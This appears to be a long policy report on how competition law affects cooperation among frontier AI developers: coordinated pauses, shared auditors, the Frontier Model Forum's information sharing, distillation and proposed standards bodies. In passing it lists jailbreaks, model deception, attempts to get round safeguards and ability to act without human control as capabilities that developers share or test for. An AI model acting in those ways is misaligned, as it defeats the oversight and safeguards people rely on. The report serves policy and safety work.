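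The CMA also invites companies to discuss a green agreement before they begin. It does not expect to fine companies that disclosed everything, received no objection and kept to the plan. In late 2023 it gave its first such informal opinion to the Fairtrade Foundation, on a scheme for supermarkets to buy more Fairtrade food. A similar service for AI safety would not need a new statute, but an opinion would not stop private lawsuits.

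Under Schedule 3 of the Competition Act, ministers can go further and exclude an agreement from the ban, even retrospectively, if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 the government announced that it would let supermarkets coordinate to keep shops supplied. It made the order about a week later, much faster than the American pandemic agreement. The order let companies share information on stocks and staff but not on costs or prices, and required them to notify the government of their agreements.

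A British minister could therefore issue an order in time for a three-month delay, and customers could not claim damages under the ban because there would be no infringement. However, the minister may know little about competition or AI and may be under pressure from the companies. Ministers could ask the AI Security Institute whether the danger is real and the CMA whether three months is too long, but the Act does not require them to. The order would have no force in the EU or the United States, so developers that sell the same model everywhere would still need permission there.

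### Responses to the slowdown proposals

On September 16, 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how to support their efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Four days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had called on developers to slow down and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that von der Leyen gave no date and named no companies.

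Von der Leyen relied heavily on the companies' own warnings, saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*). She also proposed working with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning. This work could supply the independent evidence that an exemption needs, but she did not offer developers any protection from competition law.

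Her speech met some scepticism. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked that it repeated a phrase of Anthropic's chief executive almost word for word. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided, and that the doubters pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe. Location matters less for competition law, which applies where the customers are, than for testing, which requires access to the models.

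Developers that accepted the invitation would have to be careful about what they agreed. In 2003 the European Commission fined French farmers' and slaughterers' federations €16.7 million for fixing beef prices during the mad cow crisis, even though France's agriculture minister had pressed them to reach a deal. The Commission took the minister's role into account when it set the fines, but did not accept it as a defence.

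The EU's competition chief seemed less persuaded than von der Leyen of the need for a slowdown. In September 2026 the competition chief said that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, while a senior American official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Constantin points out that nobody had asked the Commission for clearance when the developers made their proposals. A request for a guidance letter would force the Commission to choose between its president's view and its competition chief's, at least for that agreement.

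## First studies of cooperation between AI developers, 2019 to 2025

Researchers were studying cooperation between AI developers years before the developers asked for legal permission to slow down together. They began with the companies' incentives, and a detailed legal analysis followed in 2021.

### Why developers might cut corners

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why an AI company might spend less on safety than it would like to. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, but customers, courts and regulators punish unsafe drugs heavily enough to keep standards up. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on outsiders, and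 a company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes because the damage could exceed what it is able to pay.

Competition adds to the problem if being first is valuable. One developer cuts its testing to move faster, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up. They finish in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. A price war also hurts the companies in it, but it helps their customers, and competition law stops companies from agreeing to end one. A race to cut safety can hurt the public as well as the companies. Askell and colleagues admitted that the advantage of being first might be small, because companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes.

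By cooperation they meant that each company keeps up an acceptable level of spending on safety while still competing on everything else. They described the choice as a game between two companies. Being careful pays better than cutting corners if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the probability that the other company will be careful. The first company gains a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it cuts corners, and d if both cut corners. Cooperation becomes more likely as p, a or b rises, or as c or d falls.

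Suppose a company earns 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only it is careful, 12 if only it cuts corners, and 4 if both cut corners. It then earns more by cutting corners, however much it trusts its rival. If lawsuits and lost customers reduce the 12 to 7, the company does better by being careful once it sees more than a 57 percent chance that its rival will be careful too. If the company also earns 2 instead of 0 when only it is careful, that threshold falls to 40 percent. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate against a rival that cheats, so cooperation may be easier than this single-round example suggests.

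Askell and colleagues recommended correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. They also compared two American self-regulation schemes. Experts generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants for the industry, more successful than Responsible Care, a programme run by chemical companies. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions. A private AI standards body without such a regulator would be more like Responsible Care.

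### Fourteen proposals under European law

In 2021, Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tested fourteen proposals for cooperation against Article 101, the European Union's ban on agreements that restrict competition.

| Proposal | Main legal risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause: stop competing with a safer rival that is close to very advanced AI, and help it | Rivals agree not to compete | Adopt the clause alone and do not urge rivals to copy it |
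| Windfall Clause: give away part of any enormous profits | Low, but companies might limit sales to stay under the threshold | Avoid side agreements with rivals and take a share only of profits above the threshold |
| Secure enclaves: develop isolated, protected areas inside computers | Low with chip makers, higher if AI companies set a common standard | Open process and fair access |
| Monitoring one another's development | Reveals research plans | Use an independent monitor |
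| Red-teaming: attack one another's systems to find weaknesses | Reveals how the systems work | Confine the findings to a separate team |
| Sharing safety incidents | Recent incidents can reveal current research | Publish them, or pool them anonymously |
| Reporting the computing power a project used | Reveals a major cost | Have a third party combine the figures |
| Warning rivals before a publication or release | Reveals plans and invites an agreement to delay | Send the material to an independent reviewer |
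| Lending staff to a rival | Staff learn more than they need to | Keep them in safety teams, under strict contracts |
| Third-party audits | The auditor may pass secrets between rivals | Independent auditor, open to every developer |
| Bounties for people who find faults | Low, unless a rival reveals its own methods | Disclose only what is necessary |
| Common benchmarks | May shut rivals out | Open process and fair access |
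| Common records of how a system was built and run | May favour one company's software | Accept software that works equally well |
| Rules on publishing research and releasing models | Binding rules may restrict output | Keep to voluntary guidance |

Hua and Belfield usually advised using an independent third party for proposals in which rivals would learn one another's secrets. Monitoring by a rival is hard to call indispensable, as Article 101(3) requires, if a research institute could do it instead. The exception is a check that only another developer has the skill to carry out. Older information is also safer to share. The European Commission generally treats business information as historic after a year, and AI research goes out of date much faster. But waiting until information about a safety incident is no longer useful to competitors may leave it too old to help prevent another incident.

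As in the American toy case, using an intermediary does not always make an exchange lawful. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, helped chemical companies run a cartel in organic peroxides. A European court upheld the Commission's finding that the consultancy had broken competition law, even though it did not sell peroxides.

Hua and Belfield were more worried about advance warnings. In 2019 OpenAI's researchers reported that before announcing the language model GPT-2, they had been unsure whether and how soon other laboratories would build something similar. They recommended better communication between laboratories. Rivals who hear about a model before its release can point out a danger the developer has missed, but they also learn the developer's plans, and the conversation may end in an agreement to delay the model. Such an agreement could be a restriction by object, like the carmakers'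 agreement on AdBlue tanks. A reviewer with published criteria could give the same advice without telling the rivals anything.

Rules on publication raise a similar problem. It is hard to say which research is too dangerous to publish, so a large company with influence over the rules could use them to hold back a newcomer. Hua and Belfield suggested removing the dangerous passages, or showing the full paper only to an authorised group, before considering a complete ban.

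The Assist Clause comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A company that adopts such a clause on its own has not made an agreement. If several companies coordinate their clauses, they may break competition law immediately, even if the promised help is never needed. Public statements can also count as coordination. In a 2016 case, the European Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping companies had broken the law by publicly announcing future price increases.

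Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, reached a similar conclusion under American law. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent. OpenAI's charter also left unclear which projects would qualify for this help and when they would be close enough to building AGI.

Hua and Belfield thought that fairly simple precautions would greatly reduce the legal risk of cooperation. This is convincing for audits and benchmarks, which remain useful with the precautions in place, but less so for agreements meant to slow a race. The exemption from Article 101 requires that enough competition remain, which Hua and Belfield recognised as a "catch-22". If two of three developers delay a model that can hack widely used software and the third carries on, their agreement is easier to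 defend, but the third still releases the dangerous capability to the public. The cooperating developers would also have to prove that racing makes AI less safe, whereas competition law normally assumes that rivalry improves products. Hua and Belfield therefore suggested that developers also rely on ordinary cost savings, which are easier to measure.

### A scheme for pausing together

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published *Coordinated pausing*, a plan for what developers should do when a model turns out to be dangerous. As Felstead summarises it, the plan has five steps:

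1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and safety precautions are put in place.
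5. Work resumes only when the models reach certain safety thresholds.

This goes well beyond a three-month delay in releasing finished models. It would also stop training and publication, and it sets no end date.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what commits the developers to pause. Felstead assessed each under American law.

| Version | What commits the developers | Antitrust risk |
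|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Only public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual agreement | A contract among the developers, with a third party to run the tests | High, because a court may condemn it per se |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts between each developer and one auditor | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None for pauses that the law requires |

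The voluntary version is legally safe only if the developers decide separately. If, before pausing, one developer asks the others what they will do, a court may find an agreement. Under European law, a private notice of a failed test would also carry the risks that Hua and Belfield found in advance warnings.

### Why an effective pause resembles a cartel

The features that keep developers to a pause also help to prove that they had an agreement, a problem Felstead calls the "real quagmire" of coordinated pausing. Notices of failed tests, for instance, leave a record of rivals discussing their future products, and a penalty for resuming early makes it hard to argue that each developer was free to decide for itself.

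The same features encourage cooperation in the game that Askell and colleagues described. Verification gives each company more reason to trust its rivals, which raises p, and penalties reduce c, the reward for cutting corners when rivals do not. A pause without these features is easier to defend in court, but developers have less reason to join it.

Developers with good intentions can also violate competition law in more familiar ways. In Felstead's example, developers promise not to undercut one another's prices so that they can all afford safety research, and a court could treat that promise as price fixing. If one developer took business customers and another took consumers to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing the market.

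### The shared auditor

The shared auditor's role is the closest to one that a standards body could play. When one developer's model fails, the auditor notifies the other developers, whose contracts with the auditor require them to stop work on similar models too.

Felstead thinks the developers could make a respectable argument for the rule of reason if the auditor was independent and its tests were objective and left no room for discretion. The argument draws on a Supreme Court case about college football, in which the Court was willing to hear justifications in an industry where some restraints are "essential if the product is to be available at all". Teams cannot sell a football match unless they agree on the size of the field and the number of players. The comparison is weaker for AI, because a developer can build and sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals. The developers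 would have the much harder task of showing that nobody could offer a safe model unless they all paused together.

Felstead also raises the possibility that the auditor could act as a standard-setting authority. Even if the auditor qualified for the protection American law gives standards bodies, that protection would not cover the developers that paused. The law on joint research excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to cover pauses in response to specific dangers, provided that the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

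Another difficulty is that the auditor's notices could reveal commercially sensitive information. Hua and Belfield would let an auditor pass on such information only after combining or anonymising it. But if the auditor notified rivals that an unreleased model had failed a hacking test, they would learn that the model exists, roughly what it can do, and that its release will probably be late. With only three developers, leaving out the developer's name would hide very little. The auditor could instead publish the failure, without any details that might help a hacker. This would reduce the legal risk because everybody would learn of the failure at the same time.

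The auditor would also have to decide which models are similar to the one that failed. If it counted every large language model as similar, one failure could stop most of the industry. A definition written before testing would be easier to defend than one chosen afterwards, when the auditor knew whose products it would stop.

A different rule would reduce the risk further. After one failure, the auditor could test the other developers' similar models and let each developer continue if its own model passed. No developer would then have to stop only because a rival had failed, which would make the arrangement much more like an ordinary safety standard. But a developer whose model passed could win customers while the others waited. That would reward good safeguards but also bring back some of the pressure to hurry, and researchers would not get the general pause that Alaga and Schuett wanted.

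### Whether antitrust law is the real obstacle

By 2024 some people in the field were arguing that fear of antitrust law discouraged useful cooperation. That year Anthropic asked for official guidance in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. According to Felstead, it wanted regulators to explain what "permissible AI industry safety coordination" would look like. Duus (2024) argued in *Safety Haven*, a prize-winning course project, that many good-faith collaborations would probably get into trouble with antitrust regulators, and proposed a protected zone for safety research.

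Felstead makes a more careful version of the argument. He expects most safety cooperation to be lawful under the rule of reason, with pauses as the main exception, and notes that agencies have limited resources and do not investigate every contact between competitors. Legal uncertainty can still stop a lawful project. A company that drops a joint test on its lawyers' advice avoids the cost of a possible lawsuit, but the public loses most of the benefit.

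There is some evidence for this effect. Anthropic's request shows that at least one developer wanted clearer rules. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, and reports that several submissions to a federal inquiry in 2026 included requests for legal protection for safety cooperation. But companies that ask for legal protection are not neutral, and none of this evidence identifies a safety project that a company's lawyers stopped.

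Antitrust law could also be a convenient excuse for companies that do not want to cooperate. By Felstead's own account, the 2023 open letter failed because no developer could be confident the others would follow. Apparently, no frontier developer had asked the Justice Department for a business review letter by late 2025 either, although nothing seemed to prevent it. Felstead suggests they feared an unclear answer or an investigation. That is possible, but a company that badly wanted to cooperate would have had good reason to ask anyway.

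Even without an agreement, any developer can also publish its safety incidents, pay outsiders to find faults, or hire an independent auditor, so a company that does none of these things cannot reasonably blame antitrust law. Some cooperation was also going ahead under existing law. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information, though it disclosed few details about how this works.

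Fear of lawsuits and unwillingness to cooperate can reinforce each other. In the earlier example, a company was better off being careful if it saw more than a 57 percent chance that its rival would be careful too. Suppose that being careful requires an agreement, and that the risk of lawsuits reduces the value of mutual care from 10 to 8. The threshold would then rise to 80 percent. Legal protection could lower it back to 57 percent, which would persuade a company that saw a 70 percent chance of its rival being careful. A company that saw only a 30 percent chance would still refuse.

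## Withdrawn guidance, cautious information sharing and a federal inquiry, 2024 to 2026

On December 11, 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including the market-share safety zones, without replacing them. The agencies began to consider new guidelines in February 2026. In the meantime, the leading AI developers shared some safety information through their industry group, whose director told Congress that antitrust law had kept them from going further.

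### The withdrawal

The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the guidelines. The Justice Department and the FTC gave their reasons in a short joint statement:

- Courts had decided many important cases on collaboration since 2000.
- The guidelines relied on older policy statements that the agencies had already dropped.
- The safety zones risked creating safe harbours that had no basis in the antitrust statutes.
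- The guidelines used outdated methods of analysis.
- They did not deal with newer business practices and technologies, including AI.

The agencies conceded that parts of the guidelines might still describe the law correctly, but did not say which. They advised companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead. In a footnote, they stood by their 2014 statement that companies may share technical information about cyberattacks.

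Two commissioners dissented. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) said the decision left businesses "grasping in the dark", since not all of them have "antitrust lawyers on speed dial". *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) objected that the decision came 40 days before a new president took office. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024) defended the withdrawal, arguing that businesses might mistakenly rely on flawed guidance. Bedoya expected the next administration to write something better.

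Most of the agencies' reasons supported revising the guidelines, which they could have done before withdrawing the old text. The practical effect of the withdrawal is hard to measure. In the following months, the law firm Quinn Emanuel noted that neither agency had sued anyone over conduct the guidelines had covered. The withdrawal made almost no difference to the legality of an agreed three-month delay, because the guidelines had already treated a bare agreement on output as illegal per se. It mattered more for joint research, which the guidelines had given its own safety zone.

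Companies had lost another safe harbour in 2023, when the agencies withdrew their policy statements on health care. Lawyers in many industries had used the section on exchanging information. The technology think tank ITIF lists that safe harbour's conditions in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, none could supply more than a quarter of it, and it had to be impossible to work out an individual company's figures.

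Six AI developers could have met those conditions by sharing quarterly statistics on attempts to misuse their models, but three could not. A developer also could not have used the safe harbour to warn a rival about a new flaw, because the warning would be recent and would concern a particular model.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI, another large developer, is not a member, and neither is any startup. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that the Forum had put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations.

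The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and covers three categories, which the Forum describes in *FMF Information Sharing* and a later update. The categories carry different levels of antitrust risk.

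| Category | Examples | Possible antitrust problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards; tampering with training data | Little, because the information is technical |
| Threats | Suspected attackers and their methods | Rivals may agree to cut off the same customer |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks; ability to act without human control | May reveal what an unreleased model can do |

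In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in these categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This shows that rivals can exchange some sensitive safety information under existing law. But the report is the Forum's own account of a private channel, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much members share or what they withhold.

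The Frontier Model Forum handles antitrust risk mainly by limiting what its members share. They exchange technical information, and their agreement, as the Forum describes it, does not cover when they release models. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Forum (2026) called for "clearer frameworks and protections" to encourage sharing. Meserole asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government.

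### Distillation as a test case

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) traced the method to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now commonly use it to create training data.

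Distillation becomes a problem when somebody does it to a rival's model on a large scale and against its terms of service. Meserole explained that the new model can acquire the old one's capabilities without its safeguards. In April 2026 a White House memo accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. Just Security adds that Chinese laboratories release the resulting models for anyone to download and alter, so the original developer cannot block misuse.

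If a laboratory opened 30,000 accounts, 10,000 with each of three developers, and kept each account's traffic low enough to look like an ordinary customer's, each developer would see only a third of the operation. If the three shared records, they might find the same network addresses and questions. They could compare hashed prompts, which are codes computed from the text of the questions, without showing one another what their customers wrote. Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has recommended sharing this kind of information.

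ICLE cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help detect distillation but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Meserole later told Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" and gave antitrust concerns as the reason.

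Antitrust law provides a basis for treating detection and countermeasures differently. If one developer sends the others a list of suspicious network addresses and each decides for itself what to do, the exchange looks much like the sharing of cyberattack data that the agencies approved in 2014. If all three agree to close any account that one of them flags, they are jointly refusing to supply a customer, as the gas utilities did when they denied gas to households with Radiant's burner.

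The customer may also be a competitor. Toner explained that people largely accept that researchers may learn from a developer's model, as long as they are not trying to build a commercial rival. But a small American company that trains a competing model on a leading developer's outputs may threaten that developer's sales without threatening national security. If the leading developers jointly cut off its access, they would be using a security programme against a newcomer. An agreement covering only foreign campaigns that use fake accounts would be easier to defend.

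A stronger countermeasure, close to the three-month delay, would be for each developer to offer a new model only to trusted customers at first, so that distillers had to wait. But if several developers have comparable models, a distiller needs access to only one of them. As Just Security explains, the restriction would work only if the developers coordinated it, and a court might then hold it per se illegal as an output restriction.

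### How far to trust the testimony

Meserole was well placed to know what the Forum's members had discussed, and his statement was specific enough for a member to contradict. He said he would not advocate particular policies, and the Forum has a rule against lobbying, but in the written version of his testimony he asked for clearer antitrust guidance and added that guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable". The six companies behind the Forum would benefit both from legal protection and if distillation stopped producing cheap competitors.

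His testimony is therefore good evidence that the conversation did not happen, but weaker evidence that antitrust law prevented it. Just Security's article, which argues for legislation, calls antitrust fears a central obstacle but says that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Companies that compete for the same customers may not want to reveal how well they can detect abuse.

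The developers did have reason for legal doubt, because the agencies' 2014 statement covers cyber threats and it is unclear whether distillation is one. Somebody who opens fake accounts to distill a model deceives the developer, but asks the model questions much as a paying customer does and doesn't break into any network. The developers could have asked the FTC for an advisory opinion on this.

It is also uncertain how much joint action would achieve. Meserole testified that American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped reduce the lead to between 4 and 6 months. According to Just Security, Britain's AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in hacking ability in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by the middle of 2026. Neither comparison separates distillation from other causes, such as better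 research by the laboratories catching up.

### The 2026 inquiry

On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint public inquiry under docket number ATR-2026-0001. The Justice Department's announcement put three main questions to the public:

1. Which topics need more guidance, such as joint licensing or conditions on dealing with competitors?
2. Which new technologies and business models need it, such as algorithmic pricing, data sharing or collaborations over labour?
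3. Which legal, economic or technological developments should the agencies take into account?

AI safety was not among the examples, although ICLE reports that the full request for comments covered AI training data and cybersecurity. The agencies accepted comments of up to 18 pages. They extended the deadline from April 24 to May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026).

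Ferguson, who had dissented from the withdrawal, now chaired the FTC. In the announcement he accused the previous leadership of acting "entirely out of spite and resentment". Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said that replacing the guidelines would let companies cooperate lawfully and help their lawyers keep them within the law.

### What the comments asked for

Most of the commenters below wanted some form of safe harbour, but they disagreed about whether it should depend on a company's size, the kind of information it shared or the purpose of the cooperation.

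| Commenter | Main request | Role for standards bodies |
|---|---|---|
| ICLE | Safe harbours at 20 percent of the market in general and 25 percent for research | Favourable treatment of open workplace-safety and training standards |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | A safe harbour for AI safety and security | Asks government technical agencies, not a private body, to help design it |
| ITIF | The old safety zones, with a wider one for sharing information | Guidance on standard-setting, mainly about patents |
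| Computer & Communications Industry Association | A safe harbour for innovation, including AI | Not its main concern |
| RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and others | Guidance on AI security cooperation | Not their main concern |

ICLE's thresholds would do little for the largest developers, which are the most likely to discover a dangerous capability first. Two small developers with 12 percent of the market each could do joint research under the 25 percent limit. If the research succeeded and they grew to 15 percent each, ICLE would let them keep the protection for another two years. Three leading developers with 20 percent each would have a combined 60 percent and would not qualify.

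ICLE also proposed a safe harbour for data sharing, regardless of the companies' market shares. An independent third party would run the exchange and combine or anonymise the data. Companies could not include current prices, output or business plans, and outsiders would have access on equal terms. The Forum's exchange would have trouble meeting several of these conditions. It has only six members, a warning about a capability can reveal an unreleased model, and anonymous data would not help a developer find a particular fake account. ICLE's separate proposal on cybersecurity suits the exchange better, because it would allow companies to share technical signs of an attack.

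ITIF instead suggested presuming joint research lawful unless it resulted in a monopoly or duopoly. The three developers could probably meet that test if at least two other groups were doing comparable work. Counting research groups makes some sense for a young technology, since market shares are hard to measure early on. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also made this point about market shares, according to MLex's *DOJ, FTC should place safe harbors in US collaboration guidelines* (2026).

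The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research and advocacy group, proposed a safe harbour for work on AI security, such as defending models against attackers, and AI safety, meaning whether a model behaves as intended. The institute hoped this would reduce the need for heavy regulation. It also wanted the agencies to update their 2014 statement, which it said focused on details such as internet addresses and did not adequately cover jailbreaks and other weaknesses in AI models.

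The institute's definition of safety is very broad, because it includes hallucinations, which are confident-sounding false statements by models. Accuracy is one of the main things developers compete on. A safe harbour for joint work on hallucinations could cover a good deal of ordinary product development, and companies might use it to agree on how much accuracy to offer.

To prevent abuse, the institute relied on limits proposed by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel. He would exclude from protection naked agreements on price or output, restraints unrelated to the joint project, unjustified barriers to outsiders, and unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information. The three-month delay would therefore be protected only if it formed part of a genuine joint project. ICLE would likewise exclude anything illegal per se. Both proposals would help developers test models together without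 allowing a standalone agreement to delay.

The research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, Abbott and the Law Reform Institute also asked for guidance on AI security cooperation, according to Just Security.

### Objections to safe harbours

The officials who had withdrawn the old safe harbours made the main case against having them. They argued that Congress had not created safe harbours and that companies might rely on them too much. ICLE answered that safe harbours only stated which cases the agencies would bring, which every enforcer has to decide. That is a good answer to the legal objection, but companies could still rely on safe harbours too much.

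A supporter of safe harbours supplied some evidence of that danger. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (July 2026), a member of its panel of antitrust experts asked the agencies to revive the health-care statement on exchanging information, saying that many lawyers had relied on it for nearly three decades "across a broad swath of industries". The statement was a reasonable guide to what the agencies would do, but they had written it for hospitals and doctors, and it did not bind private plaintiffs.

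In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its experts about agreements to slow the release of AI. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance, including prompt business review letters. One expert opposed an exemption and thought a standards body might deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another preferred government regulation of frontier models in advance, arguing that developers had shown they could not be trusted to keep the public safe. Under that approach, a regulator could order a delay without asking rivals to agree on one.

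### No new guidelines by December 2026

The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to protect cooperation on AI security risks. Ferguson had wanted clear rules for business since 2024, but in September he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

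By early December, more than six months after comments closed, the agencies had apparently issued neither new guidelines nor a separate statement on AI safety. One of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it when technology changes. This flexibility is also a weakness for developers, because the Forum's members and their lawyers took about a year to settle what they could share, and the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in a day, without a transition period.

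## Plans for a frontier AI standards body, July 2026 onward

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models under federal oversight. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to set one up without the government. A private body could publish tests and certify models at fairly low legal risk, but it would have no more right to order a delay than the companies have.

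### Hassabis's proposal

The proposal came after two government interventions in which the companies involved had no established procedure to follow. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

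Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight, much like FINRA, which regulates American brokers under the SEC. The main terms were:

- **Board.** It would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority, alongside people from industry and government.
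- **Funding.** Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need highly paid experts and a great deal of computing power.
- **Coverage.** The body would set thresholds on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Any model above them would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Other models would be exempt.
- **Testing.** Developers would share models up to 30 days before release. The tests would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, deception, and attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.
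- **Legal force.** Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.
- **Slowdown.** If necessary, the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

The body would consult developers on the first tests and update the tests perhaps every quarter. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Secret tests could be harder to defend in court. When an appeals court upheld the National Sanitation Foundation's requirements for refrigerators, one point in their favour was that manufacturers could read them in advance. An AI body could publish the capability it tests for and the pass mark, keep the individual questions secret, and show them to an independent reviewer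 if a developer disputed a result.

Hassabis's essay covers the slowdown in only half a sentence. It does not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, how long it could last or whether a regulator would have to approve it, and it does not mention antitrust law.

### How much power the government should hold

Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explains that they disagreed about whether the government should have the final say.

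Amodei wanted a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The agency would have the power to block model releases from the day it opened. Altman proposed a US-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

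The choice affects the developers' legal position. If Amodei's agency ordered three developers to hold back their models for three months, the developers would have no agreement to defend. Altman's forum is harder to judge. A government that closes its market to an uncertified company is using public power, but if the developers themselves agreed to deny that company their models, they could face the kind of claim that Radiant Burners brought against the gas utilities.

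Altman still praised Hassabis's proposal, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". OpenAI and Anthropic then joined a plan that gave the government far less power than their chief executives had asked for. They may have seen it as a first step, or as the only plan that could go ahead in 2026.

### From a federal plan to a private one

Within days of the essay, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with the industry's help, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Accounts differ on who would have supervised the regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations article discusses a regulator that reports to the SEC, while Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*,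 writes that the Treasury wanted it to report to a Treasury official.

The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported on August 28 that progress had stalled.

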